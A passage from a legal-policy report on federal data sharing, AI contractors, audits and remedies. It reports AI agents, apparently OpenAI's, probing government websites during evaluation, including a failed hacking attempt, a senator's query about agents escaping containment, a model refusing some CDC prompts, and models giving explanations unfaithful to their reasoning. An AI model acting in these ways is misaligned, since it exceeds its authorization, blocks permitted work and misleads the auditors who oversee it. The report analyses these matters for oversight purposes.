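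The judge partly changed course in December, after the departments adopted a new policy. He ruled that immigration law clearly allowed them to share basic details such as addresses, birth dates and immigration status about people who were in the country unlawfully. He continued to block the sharing of medical information and of data about citizens and permanent residents, because the policy did not make clear what else officials would take or why they needed it. An agency that can search only for permitted fields has a much better case under this ruling than one that hands over its whole database.

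States run the federal food-aid program, SNAP. In 2025 the Department of Agriculture demanded that they hand over the names, Social Security numbers, addresses and benefit histories of everyone who had applied since 2020, saying it needed the records to find fraud and duplicate payments. More than two dozen states complied. Others sued after the department threatened to withhold money, and in October 2025 Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco barred it from penalizing them. She concluded that the food-aid statute probably prohibited the disclosures because it limits who states may share recipients' information with and for what purposes.

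The department's stated purpose is the strongest in this group of cases, because neither state can easily detect someone who collects benefits in both at once. But a national check for duplicates needs only enough information to identify each person, and states could run it under an agreement that keeps the data out of other programs.

### State voter rolls

The Justice Department has also demanded complete voter lists, including driver's license numbers and partial Social Security numbers, from most states and has sued many that refused. It relies mainly on a 1960 civil rights law that requires election officials to keep records and let the attorney general inspect them. The department says it needs the lists to check whether states are removing ineligible voters.

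In January 2026 Judge David Carter dismissed the department's suit against California, *United States v. Weber*. He found that the department had not given a proper basis for its demand under the 1960 law and that collecting the lists would violate the Privacy Act. He called the Act's notice and comment process "an essential piece of American democracy", a phrase Sooknanan later quoted in the SAVE case. Judges in Oregon and Michigan dismissed similar suits within weeks, and the department appealed.

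A state that has already handed over its list cannot easily undo this. A federal agency that holds the list can check it in bulk just by uploading it to SAVE, and the Supreme Court's stay leaves bulk checking available.

### The companies that join the data

Agencies often hire companies to connect their databases. The best-known is Palantir, whose Foundry software brings records from separate systems into one place where staff, and increasingly AI tools, can search them together.

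In April 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS, according to contract records. The system is meant to help officials choose whom to arrest, track who has left the country and manage deportation cases. The contract establishes that Palantir builds software for combining immigration data, but not that the system contains tax returns or medical records.

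Claims about wider links between federal databases come from the press. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that at least four federal agencies had adopted Palantir's Foundry software and that Palantir had held talks with SSA and the IRS. Palantir denied that it was building a master database of Americans and said its customers control their own data. In January 2026, 404 Media reported, citing a user guide, that another Palantir tool maps possible targets for ICE officers, partly using addresses from the health department. If that report is correct, a contractor's software already uses the kind of data at issue in the Medicaid lawsuit.

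Hiring a company does not give an agency a new right to the records. If the tax code forbids the IRS to give ICE an address, Palantir cannot lawfully pass it along on their behalf, and the transfer is the government's own act whether or not Palantir is a state actor. But the company does make sharing easier. Once two agencies use the same software, sharing a database may take only a change in permissions, which outsiders are unlikely to notice unless someone checks the access logs.

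## What may an agency hand over to an AI contractor, and on what terms?

An agency that may lawfully use a set of records can usually hire a company to process them. It has less freedom to let the company make the decisions, because the government is supposed to keep final authority under constitutional doctrine and federal purchasing rules. The contract determines what the company may do with the data, and sometimes whether the company can limit how the agency uses the software.

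### Giving government power to private parties

The private nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress and agencies can give government power to private parties. State action doctrine addresses a separate question, whether a company must obey the Constitution when it uses such power.

The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agree on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners. Those hours then bound every other producer. The Supreme Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the people making the rules were competitors of the people who had to follow them.

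Congress tried again, and in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) the Court upheld a version in which coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Since then, courts have mostly looked at whether an agency supervises the private party and can overrule it.

The Amtrak litigation added a concern about self-interest. A 2008 law let the railroad and a federal agency jointly write performance standards that affected the freight companies whose tracks Amtrak uses. The D.C. Circuit struck down the law as a delegation of regulatory power to a private company, but the Supreme Court held in 2015 that Amtrak counts as part of the government for this purpose. The D.C. Circuit then ruled for the freight companies on a different ground, that due process forbids a self-interested company to regulate its competitors. In 2018 the court fixed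 the problem by removing an arbitration provision, so the federal agency could block any standard Amtrak wanted.

The most recent decision is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission charges phone companies to subsidize service in rural and poor areas. A private nonprofit, with a board drawn largely from interested industries and groups, estimates each quarter how much money the program needs. If the commission does nothing for 14 days, the estimates take effect. The Court upheld the arrangement, 6 to 3. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that the nonprofit only advises, because it must follow the commission's rules and the commission may revise its figures.

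### Is an official's click enough?

If an official in the benefits hypothetical approves 400 of the AI agent's suspensions in a morning, that probably satisfies the private nondelegation doctrine after *Consumers' Research*. The agency wrote the eligibility rules, and the official can reject any suspension. Approving each one is also more than the FCC does when it lets published estimates take effect after 14 days without acting. The comparison isn't perfect, because FCC staff have only a handful of estimates to check each quarter, while no official can check 400 files in a morning.

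A stricter rule applies when an agency hands its own statutory powers to outsiders. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the D.C. Circuit presumed such transfers unlawful unless Congress had authorized them. An agency may ask outsiders for facts and advice, but it may not "rubber-stamp" their decisions and call them advice, and a vague claim of final authority does not make the transfer lawful. The 400 approvals look vulnerable under that test. Congress can remove the objection by authorizing the arrangement, as it did for the private contractors that process Medicare claims.

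Federal purchasing rules also forbid agencies to contract out "inherently governmental" functions. A 1998 statute defines these as functions so closely related to the public interest that federal employees must perform them, including work that requires discretion in applying government authority. Gathering information and making recommendations fall outside the definition. A 2011 White House policy letter adds that a contractor's work can be so extensive, or so close to a finished decision, that it effectively preempts the official's judgment. An AI agent that prepares a complete suspension for an official to approve with one click seems to fit that description. However, the policy letter gives the recipient no right to sue, and the agency will reply that applying a fixed income limit takes no discretion.

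None of these limits prevents an agency from letting software decide. If agency staff run the model on agency computers, no private party has received any power, even if no human ever looks at a file. To challenge the decision, the recipient would have to rely on due process or a statute that requires an official to make it.

### WISeR, where companies review treatment requests

The clearest current example of outsourced review is the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, an experiment by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. It began in January 2026 and covers services that CMS considers prone to fraud and waste. According to CMS, it runs until the end of 2031 in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), six technology companies carry out the reviews, while Medicare's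 existing contractors keep their other roles.

A doctor who plans one of the listed treatments can ask for approval in advance. The company uses AI and other software to compare the patient's medical records with Medicare's coverage criteria. A licensed clinician must review the request before the company denies it. The doctor may resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. If the doctor doesn't ask for approval in advance, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. CMS calls the model voluntary, but Mintz (2025), another law firm, points out that doctors and suppliers in the six states have to comply with one process or the other.

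The dispute is mostly about how the companies are paid. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that a company may receive a share of the savings when it turns down a request that fails Medicare's criteria. To calculate that share, CMS starts from the average Medicare spending on that service in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. If the company reviews a claim before Medicare pays it, CMS starts instead from the amount Medicare would have paid.

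Suppose, for illustration, that the average spending is $5,000 and the company's share after every adjustment is 10%. The company would earn $500 for a denial that stands and nothing for an approval. The American College of Physicians raised this objection with CMS before the launch. Its *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* (2025) reports its concern that the model rewards companies according to the savings they achieve.

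CMS answers that the payment rules discourage wrongful denials. A company gets nothing for a denial that a resubmission or appeal overturns, and CMS can take back money it has already paid. The company gets only one payment per patient for each service and bears the cost of every resubmission, so careless denials create unpaid work. CMS also audits decisions and can cut payments or remove a company for inaccuracy.

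Several of these safeguards work only if someone challenges the denial. KFF, a health research group, found that in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, people appealed fewer than 12% of the denials of advance approval in 2023 and won over 80% of those appeals. If doctors overturned 12 of every 100 wrongful denials in the invented example, the company would keep $44,000 for the other 88. Unlimited resubmissions should correct a larger share of wrongful denials than formal appeals do. Still, the appeals matter less than the audits, whose value depends on how many files CMS checks.

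A private nondelegation challenge to WISeR would probably fail, because CMS sets the coverage criteria and patients can appeal through Medicare's ordinary system. The payment formula is more open to challenge. In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed private insurers' hearing officers to decide Medicare disputes, partly because the insurers paid claims with federal money and had no financial stake in the result. WISeR's payment formula gives its companies such a stake. CMS could respond that Medicare has for years paid auditors a percentage of the improper payments they find, and that a patient who appeals eventually reaches a decision-maker with no financial stake.

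No court appears to have ruled on the payment formula yet. In describing the formula, CMS explains how it will score accuracy but gives no figures for denials or reversals. Those figures would be the best evidence of whether the incentive distorts decisions.

### What agencies must put in AI contracts

The main rules on buying AI are in M-25-22, a memorandum that the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025. It covers solicitations from the autumn of 2025 onward, and older contracts when an agency renews them. It excludes national security systems. Its most important provisions for records about people are these:

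- **Training:** Contracts must permanently bar the vendor from using non-public agency data, or the system's outputs, to train commercial or public models unless the agency explicitly consents.
- **Ownership:** The agency has to settle who owns the data and anything the vendor builds with it, and make sure it can move both to another supplier.
- **Monitoring:** The agency needs enough access to test the system regularly. For high-impact AI, the contract must let the agency meet OMB's separate safeguards for using such systems.
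- **Privacy:** According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies must have processes that ensure compliance with privacy law whenever they buy AI that handles personal data, or a contractor uses it on their behalf.

The training rule addresses a risk that older privacy law barely covered. A vendor can return every file at the end of a contract and still keep a model trained on them. But the agency can waive the rule, and the people in the files have no say in the decision. The privacy rule mostly repeats duties that agencies already had. GAO compared OMB's AI guidance with ten privacy challenges that experts had identified and found that the guidance fully addressed only two, the need for staff skills and the ability to expand AI use with privacy protections in place.

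Audit rights are worth bargaining for before the agency signs the contract. Without them, an agency can end up like Houston's school district, unable to explain the scores its software produced. With a contractual right to the agent's logs, test results and error rates, an agency can investigate a bad match and produce the evidence if a court asks for it.

Cloud services also need security authorization, usually through a government-wide program called FedRAMP. Assessors check safeguards such as access controls and encryption, and agencies can reuse the result. Authorization does little to show whether an agency may lawfully combine two databases on the service.

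The company that signs the contract often builds on a subcontractor's model. The agency's terms bind the subcontractor only if the contractor includes those terms in the agreement between the two companies. The Privacy Act's contractor provision has the same weakness, because it also works through contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA) has tried to standardize these terms. A draft clause it published in March 2026 would have barred training on government data, made contractors responsible for the AI developers they rely on, and required a license for any lawful government purpose. Companies objected to the clause's breadth, and GSA did not adopt it that spring. GSA issued its AI purchasing policy in October.

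### Can a vendor forbid surveillance?

The requirement to allow every lawful use also caused the year's largest dispute between the government and an AI company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Defense Department use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The dispute tested whether a vendor can restrict surveillance more than the law does, though it did not involve a particular database of personal records.

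The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the background. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the two restrictions applied throughout the Department's use. In July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", and the company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

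Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The company also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no vendor should have a veto over military operations. His under secretary, Emil Michael, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a conflict. He cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

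There are good arguments both for and against letting vendors restrict how agencies use their AI. Voters can remove a president but not a company's executives, and a vendor able to forbid surveillance could also forbid something the public wants. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But a contract allowing "all lawful uses" permits a great deal, because the Fourth Amendment offers little protection against new searches of records the government already holds. A vendor's restriction might be the only rule against such a search.

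On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Department formally labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts.

| | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
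|---|---|---|
| Statute | A defense procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No | Yes, because notice after the exclusion was enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She noted that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Department installed it. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed the company about a new contract, writing "we are very close here". He had written the risk assessment while negotiating with Anthropic, although regulations assign that job to the Department's under secretary for intelligence. Lin also ruled that the statute gave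 Hegseth no power to order contractors to boycott the company.

The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) was more sympathetic to the Department. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he held that the company's motives did not matter. He answered the point about installed models by noting that the Department would need new versions, which Anthropic would train.

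Katsas rejected the speech claim because of the timing. According to an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Department had still hired it and acted only when contract talks collapsed. That explains well why the Department ended the relationship. It explains less convincingly why the government also told contractors with no military use for Claude to cut ties with Anthropic, although that wider ban was mainly at issue in California.

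Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby verbs in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deceptive, subversive acts and does not cover a contractor openly enforcing its terms. Bot Mutiny reports that she warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for favoring a dictionary over Congress's account of the threats it had in mind. Henderson's reading seems better, because the majority's would make almost any vendor that builds safety limits into its software a potential risk.

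The 2018 law gives this power to the heads of other agencies too. A benefits agency could in theory use it against a vendor that refused to let its AI agent search medical records for immigration enforcement. But the agency head would have to determine in writing that excluding the vendor was necessary to protect national security, which would be hard to justify for a system that pays benefits.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicts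 that the full court will take the case, because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had already appealed Lin's earlier temporary order and was expected to appeal her August ruling as well, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

Neither court held that a vendor can make the government accept its limits. Even Lin wrote that the Department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". If a company refuses to sell AI for surveillance, the agency can buy from a competitor that has no objection. The restriction therefore protects the public only while the agency wants that vendor's product more than the forbidden use.

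### Who can enforce the terms?

Normally, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. If a vendor trains a model on benefits files in breach of its contract, the agency can withhold payment, claim damages, end the contract or demand that the vendor stop. But the agency may prefer to do nothing, especially if it depends on the system or informally approved the breach. If the agency breaks the vendor's terms, the vendor can't enforce them unless it learns of the breach. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy.

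The recipient whose payment stopped could argue that the contract exists partly for her benefit. Contract law lets outsiders sue on that basis only if the parties meant to give them enforceable rights, and courts are reluctant to find that intent in government contracts. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), public health clinics sued drug companies for overcharging them in breach of pricing agreements with the federal government. The Supreme Court ruled against the clinics even though the agreements existed to get them lower prices. The agreements only repeated duties from a statute that gave the clinics no right to sue, and the Court would not let them avoid that limit by suing on the contract.

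A clause that applies the Privacy Act to a vendor has the same problem, because it repeats statutory duties that the recipient cannot enforce against the company. She may also never see the clause, since agencies often withhold or redact contracts that contain commercial secrets. An employee of the vendor may be better placed to use the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf, and share in any recovery, when a contractor gets paid by lying about something important, such as whether it trained its models on agency data.

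## Who audits AI tools inside government, and what have they found?

Since the recipient in the benefits hypothetical cannot enforce the vendor's contract, she depends on others to check the system. No single body has that job. Agency officials check first, inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) may look later, and Congress and outside researchers occasionally step in. Their published reports mostly describe missing tests, incomplete lists of tools and weak control over who can open records. None of these reports appears to examine an AI agent that acts on people's benefits.

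### The safeguards in M-25-21

In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo usually cited by its number, M-25-21, White House budget office (OMB) director Russell Vought told federal agencies to adopt AI faster and to put minimum safeguards on "high-impact" uses.

An AI use is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights, access to government services, or health and safety. The definition also covers effects on critical infrastructure and strategic assets. Under the memorandum, agencies must presume that certain uses qualify, including deciding whether someone is still eligible for benefits and detecting fraud in government services. An official who thinks such a use does not qualify must explain why in writing to the agency's chief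 AI officer.

A use can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision, so having an official click to approve it would not by itself exempt the benefits agent. The agency could argue, though, that the official's own judgment was the principal basis for the decision.

The memorandum's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. Its safeguards would therefore not cover a federal version of Michigan's MiDAS. The memorandum also excludes national security systems, and its safeguards do not bind the intelligence agencies.

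For everything else that counts as high-impact, agencies must follow seven practices.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Example for the benefits agent |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test for the results it expects in the real world, and plan for the risks | Run the agent on past cases with known answers and count the wrong matches |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data quality, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights, and have an official sign to accept the risk | Ask whether wage data identifies people reliably enough |
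| Monitoring | Keep testing for harm, including after changes to the system | Check whether wrong flags increase after the vendor updates the model |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and manage the risks | Tell staff how often a flag is wrong |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight that suits the use and, when practicable, a fail-safe | Let staff halt all suspensions at once |
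| Appeals | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" | Let the recipient show that she never worked for the employer |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, "where appropriate" | Ask recipients whether they understand the letters |

An agency often can't see inside a vendor's model. In that case it may query the system and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. The second method depends on the vendor running the test honestly.

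Chief AI officers can let a small, short pilot go ahead without the seven practices, though the agency should still apply them where practicable. They can also waive a practice after finding in writing that it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or seriously impede critical operations. They must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and reconfirm it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. The critical operations ground is broad, and an agency with a large backlog of claims could plausibly use it.

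Vought also wrote that the memorandum creates no rights for the public. The recipient could not sue just because the agency had skipped one of the seven practices.

### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document the safeguards for each high-impact use of AI or safely stop that use. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

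The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrawn four others from deployment. The Labor Department said it had paused or stopped every noncompliant use. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring and no independent review. The State Department's inventory gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

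The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had published no update. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but it had known about the deadline for a year. One of its high-impact tools is Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and identify them by biometric matching.

Some agencies reclassified their tools as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. Those decisions may be right, since an office assistant rarely decides anything about a member of the public. But reclassifying a tool removes the safeguards, and the agency that wants to use the tool decides whether to reclassify it.

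These updates are also weak evidence that the safeguards work, because a completed form records an agency's claim that it tested a system but not how many mistakes the test found.

### AI officers and privacy officers

Each agency's chief AI officer runs this process. The officer sets up the method for identifying high-impact uses, can overrule an official who says a use does not qualify, and keeps the agency's inventory. The officer can also stop a tool, but Vought told these officers to promote AI as well. The "independent" reviewer of an impact assessment only has to be someone in the agency who did not help develop the system.

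An advantage of internal review is that an AI officer can demand changes before anyone loses a payment, while outside auditors usually arrive afterward. But the contract largely determines how much of a vendor's system the officer can see.

Agencies also have senior privacy officials, and OMB's purchasing rules require agencies to involve them early when buying AI that handles personal data. But these officials may lack the necessary knowledge. According to GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026), privacy officials at 20 of 24 major agencies reported in 2022 that they had difficulty applying privacy requirements to new technologies such as AI. Thirteen of those agencies blamed a lack of guidance or expertise.

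### Inventories that miss tools

An officer or auditor can only check tools they know about. Federal law requires most agencies to list their AI uses every year, but two audits found serious weaknesses in those lists.

GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) examined the IRS's internal inventory of AI uses, which listed 126 active uses in June 2025. The IRS could withhold 65 of them from the public list because they were too sensitive or were exempt research projects. The internal inventory was missing several AI tools that the IRS had contracted for to help build criminal cases. Another tool, which looks for possible insider threats among users of IRS systems, took more than two and a half years to appear in the inventory.

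The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, but it has fewer people to carry them out. Its research and analytics group told GAO that it had lost 63 employees who worked full- or part-time on AI.

The Department of Agriculture asks the people responsible for AI tools to report them once a year and relies on their answers, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). Inspectors could not verify that the department's list of 82 uses was complete and accurate. The department most needs to find unapproved AI tools, but people who start using them are unlikely to report them.

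### Inspectors general after the 2025 removals

Most large agencies have an inspector general, who investigates from inside the agency and reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. Inspectors general can see their agency's records and subpoena documents from outside companies, which could include an AI vendor's logs and test results. They can recommend changes but cannot order them.

In January 2025, President Trump removed about 17 inspectors general by email without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that federal law required. Eight of them sued. In September, Judge Ana Reyes ruled the removals unlawful but refused to reinstate the eight because the president could give proper notice and remove them again.

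The eight included the inspectors general for Agriculture, Veterans Affairs, and Health and Human Services. All three offices have since worked on AI:

- At Agriculture, inspectors reported in May 2026 that 73 of the 82 AI uses had started without the security authorization that the department requires. They also picked eight uses that looked high-impact and found that the department had not performed or documented the required reviews. The USDA Office of Inspector General blamed officials for putting AI adoption ahead of security and governance. The department agreed and promised fixes by the end of 2026.
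- At Veterans Affairs, inspectors found that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use* reports that they published this before finishing their review because they saw a possible danger to patients.
- At Health and Human Services, inspectors announced an audit in July 2026 of whether the department has proper controls over its AI tools, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

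Inspectors elsewhere have found similar problems. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reports that inspectors praised the Department of Homeland Security for appointing a chief AI officer but listed 20 areas for improvement. According to MeriTalk, the Energy Department's inspector general said in December 2025 that the agency had no department-wide framework for governing AI.

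This work shows that the offices can still criticize their agencies, but not which audits they decided not to start. An official whom the president can dismiss overnight has a reason to avoid politically sensitive audits. The inspectors also mostly examined policies and paperwork, which is a sensible place to begin but does not reveal how often a tool attaches someone's wages to the wrong person.

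### GAO's privacy audit

GAO is more independent of the president because it works for Congress, and only Congress can remove its head, the comptroller general. The president still nominates a new comptroller general when the 15-year term ends, as Gene Dodaro's did in December 2025. GAO has a legal right to agencies' records and can examine many contractors' records that relate directly to their federal contracts, but agencies do not have to follow its recommendations.

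For its March 2026 privacy audit, GAO held a three-day online panel with 12 experts, who identified 10 privacy risks from AI and 13 challenges in dealing with them. GAO excluded three challenges that it could not reasonably expect OMB's guidance to address, such as gaps in federal statutes. It found that the guidance fully addressed two of the remaining ten and partially addressed the other eight.

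The partial answers leave out some practical details. For example, OMB tells agencies to test AI models but doesn't explain how to do so without exposing the sensitive records that a realistic test may need. It also doesn't explain how to cover AI in privacy impact assessments. GAO recommended that OMB list known privacy risks for agencies and address the eight gaps through more guidance or information sharing. OMB did not comment, and GAO lists both recommendations as open.

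The audit is good evidence of what the guidance contains, but weaker evidence of how well agencies protect people's records, because GAO did not test any agency's AI system and an agency may do more than the guidance requires.

### GAO's reviews of DOGE access

GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026) reviews DOGE's access to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, the part of the Treasury that makes most federal payments. The review concerned access by people, not AI. It covers two DOGE employees' actual use of records between January and April 2025.

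Employee B could view, copy and print data in three payment systems. The bureau also mistakenly let B change data in one of them for about a day. GAO found no sign in the system logs that B had changed anything. B had not signed the bureau's security rules or completed its security training. On January 30, B emailed an unencrypted file to two DOGE staff at another agency without approval. It listed the names of more than 350 people and the amounts that the U.S. foreign aid agency had paid them. The bureau's software was not set up to catch such emails to other agencies, so officials found this one only when they examined B's laptop after B resigned.

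The bureau called the disclosure "low risk" because the file contained no Social Security numbers or addresses. It could not document whether its privacy officer had agreed, because officials had discussed the disclosure by phone and the officer had since retired. GAO tested 14 security controls and found that the bureau had fully implemented only five.

Employee A's access was harder to check because A had no account and asked bureau staff to open payment systems and show the data "over the shoulder". The logs did not link this activity to A, so the bureau could not give GAO a complete list of the systems A saw. Neither former employee had answered GAO's requests to talk, and GAO is still investigating A's access.

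GAO's *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026) found that DOGE staff on loan to the board, which handles disputes between unions and employers, did not use its systems between April 16 and July 25, 2025. A whistleblower had alleged that DOGE staff took data from the board before that period. GAO left those earlier weeks to the board's inspector general to avoid duplicating an investigation, so its finding does not resolve the allegation.

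### The privacy board and Congress

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a small independent agency that reviews how counterterrorism programs affect privacy. It can see agencies' classified records and ask the attorney general to subpoena documents from companies. Even at full strength it would have little to do with a benefits agent, because its authority covers only counterterrorism.

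In January 2025, President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members. That left one member, and the board needs three for a quorum. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended that ruling in July.

Congress has much broader powers. Its committees can hold hearings, subpoena agencies and companies, and withhold money from a program. In practice, the majority party controls the subpoenas, and members of the minority can usually only send requests. The lawmakers who asked GAO to review DOGE's access at the Treasury were all Democrats, who were then in the minority in both chambers.

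In one such request, sent on September 9, 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI to list every incident in which its AI agents had escaped containment and acted without authorization, and gave it about two weeks to reply. A company doesn't have to answer a senator's letter, but it may do so to avoid bad publicity.

### OpenAI's agents on government websites

Outside researchers have no legal right to inspect an agency's systems or a vendor's. They depend on published documents, access that companies choose to give them, and traces that software leaves on the public internet. In September 2026, researchers used such traces to find AI agents active on government websites. The agents were not working for the government, and the known incidents involved public websites, not agencies' internal files on people.

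OpenAI made the first disclosure on September 25. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the company's agents had accessed public information from the Census Bureau and two Securities and Exchange Commission websites. OpenAI said it had found no access to nonpublic information, use of the commission's logins or changes to its data. The company was reviewing how its agents had used the internet during training and evaluation.

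Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported more activity the same day and published the details five days later. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Portuguese web archive and another public dataset to show that agents sent more than 200,000 requests to an Education Department website on June 17. The requests included a rudimentary hacking attempt, which failed. The agents seem to have been looking up school statistics for a test question, so probably nobody had asked them to hack anything. The department said it found no evidence that its website or databases were affected.

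The researchers also found agents probing websites in five states and other federal websites, including those of the White House and the Justice Department. They found no case in which an agent obtained information that was not already public.

It is not certain who ran all of these agents. More than 10,000 of the requests to the Education Department carried a tag beginning with "oai", which points to OpenAI. Cable and colleagues were less confident about who was behind similar failed attempts on Canada's national archive, and Transluce said some of the activity on U.S. sites was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI". OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

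The results are reassuring about personal records, but the data are limited. Public archives capture a fraction of internet traffic and would not capture an agent's work inside a benefits database, so auditors need an agency's own logs to examine activity inside it. The researchers also alerted the Education Department more than three months after the attempt.

### What an audit of an AI agent needs

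An inspector general who wanted to find out how another woman's wages ended up in the recipient's file would need six kinds of information. Current rules require some of these, mainly through the general security controls that federal agencies must apply to their computer systems.

| Information | What it would show | Do current rules require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether the agent or an employee opened the file | Partly. Security rules require agencies to identify users, but a separate identity for each agent is still a NIST proposal |
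| Permissions | Whether the agent could stop payments or only flag people | Yes, under general security rules |
| Query log | Which wage records the agent opened, and when | Mostly. Agencies must log activity on their systems, but no rule clearly requires them to keep every step an agent takes |
| Model version | Which system made the match | Partly. M-25-21 requires agencies to reassess AI after major changes, but not to record the version behind each decision |
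| Reasons | Why the agent treated two women as one | Not under M-25-21, though due process and the Privacy Act may require the agency to explain the result to the recipient |
| Human approvals | Who approved the suspension, and how long they spent on it | Partly. M-25-21 requires suitable oversight and a signature accepting the risk of the whole system, but not a record of each approval |

In the Treasury review, GAO could check what employee B did because B had an account, but it could not reconstruct what employee A saw through other people's accounts. An AI agent that uses an employee's login creates a similar problem, because the log would show only the employee's name.

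An inspector should check the agent's stated reasons more carefully, because an AI model can give a plausible explanation that does not match how it reached its answer. The inspector should compare the explanation with the records the agent opened, then run the same model version on the same files several times. If the agent matches the two women in only some runs, the inspector has learned that its matching is inconsistent, which no written explanation would have revealed.

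When a vendor runs the model, the version history and the agent's intermediate steps may exist only on the vendor's servers. M-25-21 calls for agencies' monitoring to be traceable only "where possible". The agency therefore has to require the vendor, before the agent starts work, to keep these records, because a subpoena can't recover steps that weren't saved.

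## Who can a person sue when an AI system misuses or misreads their records?

An inspector general may find out why the recipient's payment stopped, but cannot compensate her. She can usually recover the missed payments through the program's appeals process. If she was evicted while waiting and wants compensation for that, she has to sue. She may have a constitutional claim for damages against the company that ran the AI agent if a state agency runs the program, but almost certainly not if a federal agency does.

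### If a state or county stopped the payment

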